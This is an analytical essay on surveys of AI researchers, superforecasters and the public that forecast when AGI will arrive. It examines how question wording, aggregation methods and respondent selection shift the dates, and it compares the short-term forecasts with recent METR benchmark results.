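An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In all four surveys it was more than half a century later. AI Impacts assigns question variants at random, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks the different definitions and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of abilities, while "every occupation" makes them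 think of a particular nurse or judge and everything that person does in a day.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecast much more than eight years of news about AI did. The forecast date for tasks moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, but in the 2024 survey the date for occupations was still 56 years later than the date for tasks.

Most reports quote only the date for tasks. AI Impacts admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that leaving out the answers about occupations biased its headline figure. If the two questions mean the same thing, as logic suggests, 2042 is the earlier of two answers from the same population, and nobody has shown that it is better. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022 with the wording unchanged, so the trend is more trustworthy than either date.

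Even the trend is easy to overstate. Portfolio points out that the expected wait for machines to do every task fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight years of that drop come from the passage of time, and the other 19 from changed opinions. The forecasts also assume that science continues without major disruption, so they leave out the chance that a war or a worldwide ban delays AI.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

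AI Impacts asks some people for the years by which the chance of an event will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks others for the chance that it will have happened by certain fixed years (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). People asked the second way have generally given later forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it is unclear which version is more accurate.

When a survey asks for probabilities by fixed dates instead of the year when the chance reaches 50%, the analyst also has to estimate that year. Suppose a researcher says there is a 20% chance within 50 years, and nobody asks about later dates. If the chance in each year stays constant, the total reaches 50% after about 155 years. If the yearly chance instead grows steadily from zero, the total reaches 50% after about 88 years. Both assumptions fit the researcher's answer, so the analyst's choice between them shifts the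 estimate by about 67 years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined how analysts combine the answers to the AI Impacts surveys. They first fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and he points out that both steps require judgment. Combining the curves involves choosing between means and medians, as pooling any forecasts does.

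In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, the forecast depended heavily on how the answers were summarized. The median answer for when one system could do 99% of tasks was 50 years away, but a few extremely distant dates raised the mean to 106. Fitting a curve to each person's answers and taking the median of the curves gave 56 years. The analysis excluded answers from fifteen people that implied AI would never do 99% of tasks, because no number could represent them. All three figures are therefore somewhat too early to represent everyone's opinion.

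In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, people who were asked how many years it would take to automate all labour gave a median answer of 100. The combined forecast, which also included answers from people asked for probabilities, was about 120 years.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

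Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

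Multiplying the 80% by the chances for each date gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The panel's estimate therefore reaches an even chance at around 2057, not 2050. These figures are approximate because they come from medians of many people's answers, and medians don't multiply exactly.

The panel's forecast is also about when there will be agreement that AGI has arrived, which could be years after it does. Adding to the confusion, a footnote in the same post describes AGI as a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. It is much harder to outperform every lawyer, for example, than to outperform nine out of ten.

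An earlier LEAP question shows how much such wording can matter. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would say that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability. But the average would also be 23% if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, even though none of them would then expect most panellists to choose it. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its report after readers objected.

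Another criticism, made in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, is that even the slow scenario contained disputed claims, including one about household robots. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people forecast questions with detailed written criteria, did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. A LEAP panellist who agreed with them had no scenario slow enough to choose. Metaculus avoids this problem by asking about the robot separately, but its forecasters are volunteers, so its figure reflects only the views of people who chose to answer.

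Looser definitions produce much earlier dates. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

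| Who answered | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
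| Cybernews' researchers, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 66% say it exists or will within five years |

LEAP's definition is harder to meet than Cybernews', but in most ways easier to meet than AI Impacts'. It excludes physical work, allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people and does not require it to beat everyone at everything. If LEAP's and AI Impacts' respondents had the same opinions, LEAP's date would probably be earlier than AI Impacts' date for tasks, unless panellists take a long time to agree. Instead it is eight years later, though it is 48 years earlier than AI Impacts' date for occupations. Which group seems more optimistic therefore depends on which AI Impacts question is used.

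The Cybernews sample is too small to support precise percentages, and some of its respondents' answers are hard to reconcile. Just over half said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have said both this and that AGI exists or will arrive within five years. They may expect the breakthrough very soon, or have answered each question without thinking about the others.

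### Asking about effects

All these questions concern abilities or people's opinions of them. LEAP also asks about AI's effect on society, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (of the century), agriculture is at level 9 (of the millennium), and the rise of humans is at level 10.

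This is the closest a major survey has come to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Together, levels 9 and 10 give about a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as farming's. Superforecasters put that chance at about 32%.

This is higher than the chance of about 20% that the same panel's answers implied for agreement on AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a mean and the other comes from medians. But the answers are consistent only if AI can change the world before it meets the panel's strict definition of AGI, as Karnofsky expected.

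Economists who are asked about growth give much more modest answers. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They gave everyone three scenarios for AI progress to 2030 and asked about the economic effects of each. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, summarises the results:

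| Progress in AI by 2030 | Typical forecast for growth |
|---|---|
| Slow | Almost no change |
| Moderate | 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher a year |
| Rapid | Substantially higher, but above 4% a year only among people in the AI industry |

The rapid scenario already describes something close to AGI, so most respondents must think, like Clancy, that bottlenecks or slow adoption, rather than limited capabilities, will keep growth low. Their answers are evidence against explosive growth soon after AGI arrives. They are weaker evidence about later decades, because the forecasts cover only about five years and firms took longer than that to reorganise around electricity.

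Klement concludes that experts broadly agree on a moderate effect at best, but this is too strong for the rapid scenario, about which he also reports enormous disagreement. He suspects that specialists expect more growth partly because they are promoting their own industry. They may also know more about what AI can do, but the scenario specified AI's capabilities for all respondents, so technical knowledge should matter less here than in a forecast of AGI.

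Superforecasters gave a nearly one-in-three chance that AI would have an impact as large as farming's by 2040, while a different group of superforecasters expected economic growth of 4% or less even after rapid progress. Both forecasts could be right if most of the growth comes after 2030, or if AI changes politics and daily life more than it changes output. Asking the same people both questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

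### Who answers

People who attend AGI conferences expect AGI sooner. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI groups gave the earliest dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared attendees of a conference on human-level AI with attendees of two general AI conferences, controlling for job, region and sex. For most scenarios, the human-level AI group expected to wait about half as long (assuming the analysis used natural logarithms) and was more certain. This may be because they had studied the subject more closely, or because people who think AGI is centuries away rarely attend conferences about it.

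A public event at Harvard attracted an even less typical audience. Organisers asked people beforehand how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference to self-selection, changes in the question, and progress in AI between the two surveys.

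AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by writing to every author it can reach at its chosen venues, not revealing the topic in the invitation, and paying people to respond. In 2023, 15% replied. In its *FAQ*, the group compares this with 4% for another recent survey of AI researchers and argues that rates around 10% are normal for invitation lists this long. It also looked up non-respondents in 2023 to check whether they differed from the people who replied. Such checks can compare age or country, but they can't show whether non-respondents expected AGI later than respondents did.

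In 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at these venues, which would make the survey's dates too late for the field as a whole. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may also include too many people who are optimistic about the field. That would make the dates too early, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

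*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, compared the company's staff with American adults. In the survey, 91% of staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

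The second difference may be partly real, because AI can already do much more for a programmer than for a plumber. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. The staff see unreleased models, but they also have a financial and personal stake in AI's success, and the survey can't separate the effects of that knowledge and that stake.

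LEAP's experts are more varied. Of the 277 who answered its second wave in 2025, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). This mixture suits questions about society better than questions about algorithms. It also means the median expert's answer could change if the institute recruited more engineers and fewer policy researchers, even if nobody changed their mind.

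The panellists also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports how likely they thought it was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famously hard problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

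### When forecasters argue

Most survey respondents answer alone, so some of their disagreement could come from not having heard one another's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments and tried to persuade each other. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century as nearly 3%, but that was the AI experts' figure. The superforecasters' estimate was much lower, and the discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

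The institute later organised an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together, to find out why people who were very worried about AI disagreed with people who were not. The two sides again ended with very different views.

If the disagreement had come mainly from private evidence, people should have moved closer as they shared it. They didn't, which suggests that they interpret the same evidence differently. Someone combining such forecasts should treat the groups as holding competing views, and has little reason to push the average closer to 0% or 100%. However, both projects concerned catastrophe, and people might be easier to persuade about dates.

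Experts in a recent Delphi study also ended with different priorities. Researchers at MIT recruited 272 people from 37 countries, who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. When participants listed their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, according to IDM.

### The record so far

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2042 or 2050, but shorter forecasts give some evidence of how carefully people answer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four questions about events that could plausibly happen within three years, such as the arrival of fully self-driving cars. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave at least one of these events a probability of 0% or 100%. Very few people can know enough to be that certain, so about a quarter of the sample was probably overconfident or answering quickly.

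The same experts also overestimated growth in computing. OpenAI had found that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months. The experts' combined forecast gave this trend a better than 75% chance of continuing for ten years, which would have meant growth of about 20 billion-fold. Many respondents may not have calculated that figure. The slower pace that Besiroglu gave in 2023 implies only million-fold growth over the same period.

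More recent errors seem to go the other way. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can reliably complete, based on how long they take a human expert. When LEAP's survey opened in April 2026, the best AI system could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already most of the increase that the experts had expected by the end of the year.

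One model's result does not establish a new trend, since progress on this measure comes in jumps. But the experts' short-term and long-term forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Their forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight-hour tasks around September 2027, yet the median expert gave 2030. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is much closer to what their own short-term forecast implies. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may have considered the two questions separately.

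Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on the institute's panel is underestimating progress. The panel has begun to adjust its forecasts. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals barely changed their forecasts, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level. The panel's next wave, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, dealt with catastrophes and other harms, so it doesn't show whether forecast dates for AGI have changed too.

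A reader could respond by moving the panel's date for AGI earlier, but the record doesn't show by how much. METR's tasks are software work with a clear test of success. The panel's definition of AGI also covers the work of lawyers, managers and teachers, which is often harder to check, so an expert could badly underestimate progress on the benchmark and still be right about 2050.
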